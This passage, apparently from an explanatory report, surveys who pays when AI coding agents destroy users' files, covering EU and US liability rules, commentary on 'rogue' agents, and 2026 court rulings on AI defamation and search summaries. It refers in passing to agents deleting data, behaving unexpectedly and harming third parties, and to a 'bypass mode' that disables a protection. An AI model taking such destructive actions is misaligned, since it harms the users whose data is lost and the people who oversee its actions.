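Many of the losses in the 2025 and 2026 cases involved professional data, so the new rules would have done little for those victims. Tassos could not rely on the new rules because he lost his files in 2025. A photographer in the same position after 9 December would have to show that the pictures were private. Businesses must rely on their contracts and national law. A business may have to compensate its own customers, and employers usually pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work.

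American law varies by state. Many courts draw on the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Foreseeable risks can include misuse, and a warning doesn't necessarily excuse a maker that could have removed the danger by changing the design. In most states, a user's carelessness reduces the compensation. These rules are broadly similar to the EU's, but US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. A user who loses files may therefore have to prove that the vendor was negligent.

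Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law is adequate if agents can harm third parties even when companies and users take reasonable care. Nobody would then be negligent, and the victim might receive nothing. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may see an agent's unexpected behaviour as a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. Several US senators from both parties want to impose civil and criminal liability on makers and users of advanced models when the models are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

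No court appears to have decided who must pay when a coding agent destroys data. The nearest rulings concern false statements by AI. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a US court refused to dismiss a defamation case against Google over its AI's statements. The ruling doesn't make Google liable.

Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries. The court rejected Google's defence that "users can check for themselves" and know not to trust AI blindly. A vendor that blamed a user for approving a bad command would be making a similar argument. The ruling would help a user less in a dispute over bypass mode, because people who read a search summary have not switched off a protection after a warning.
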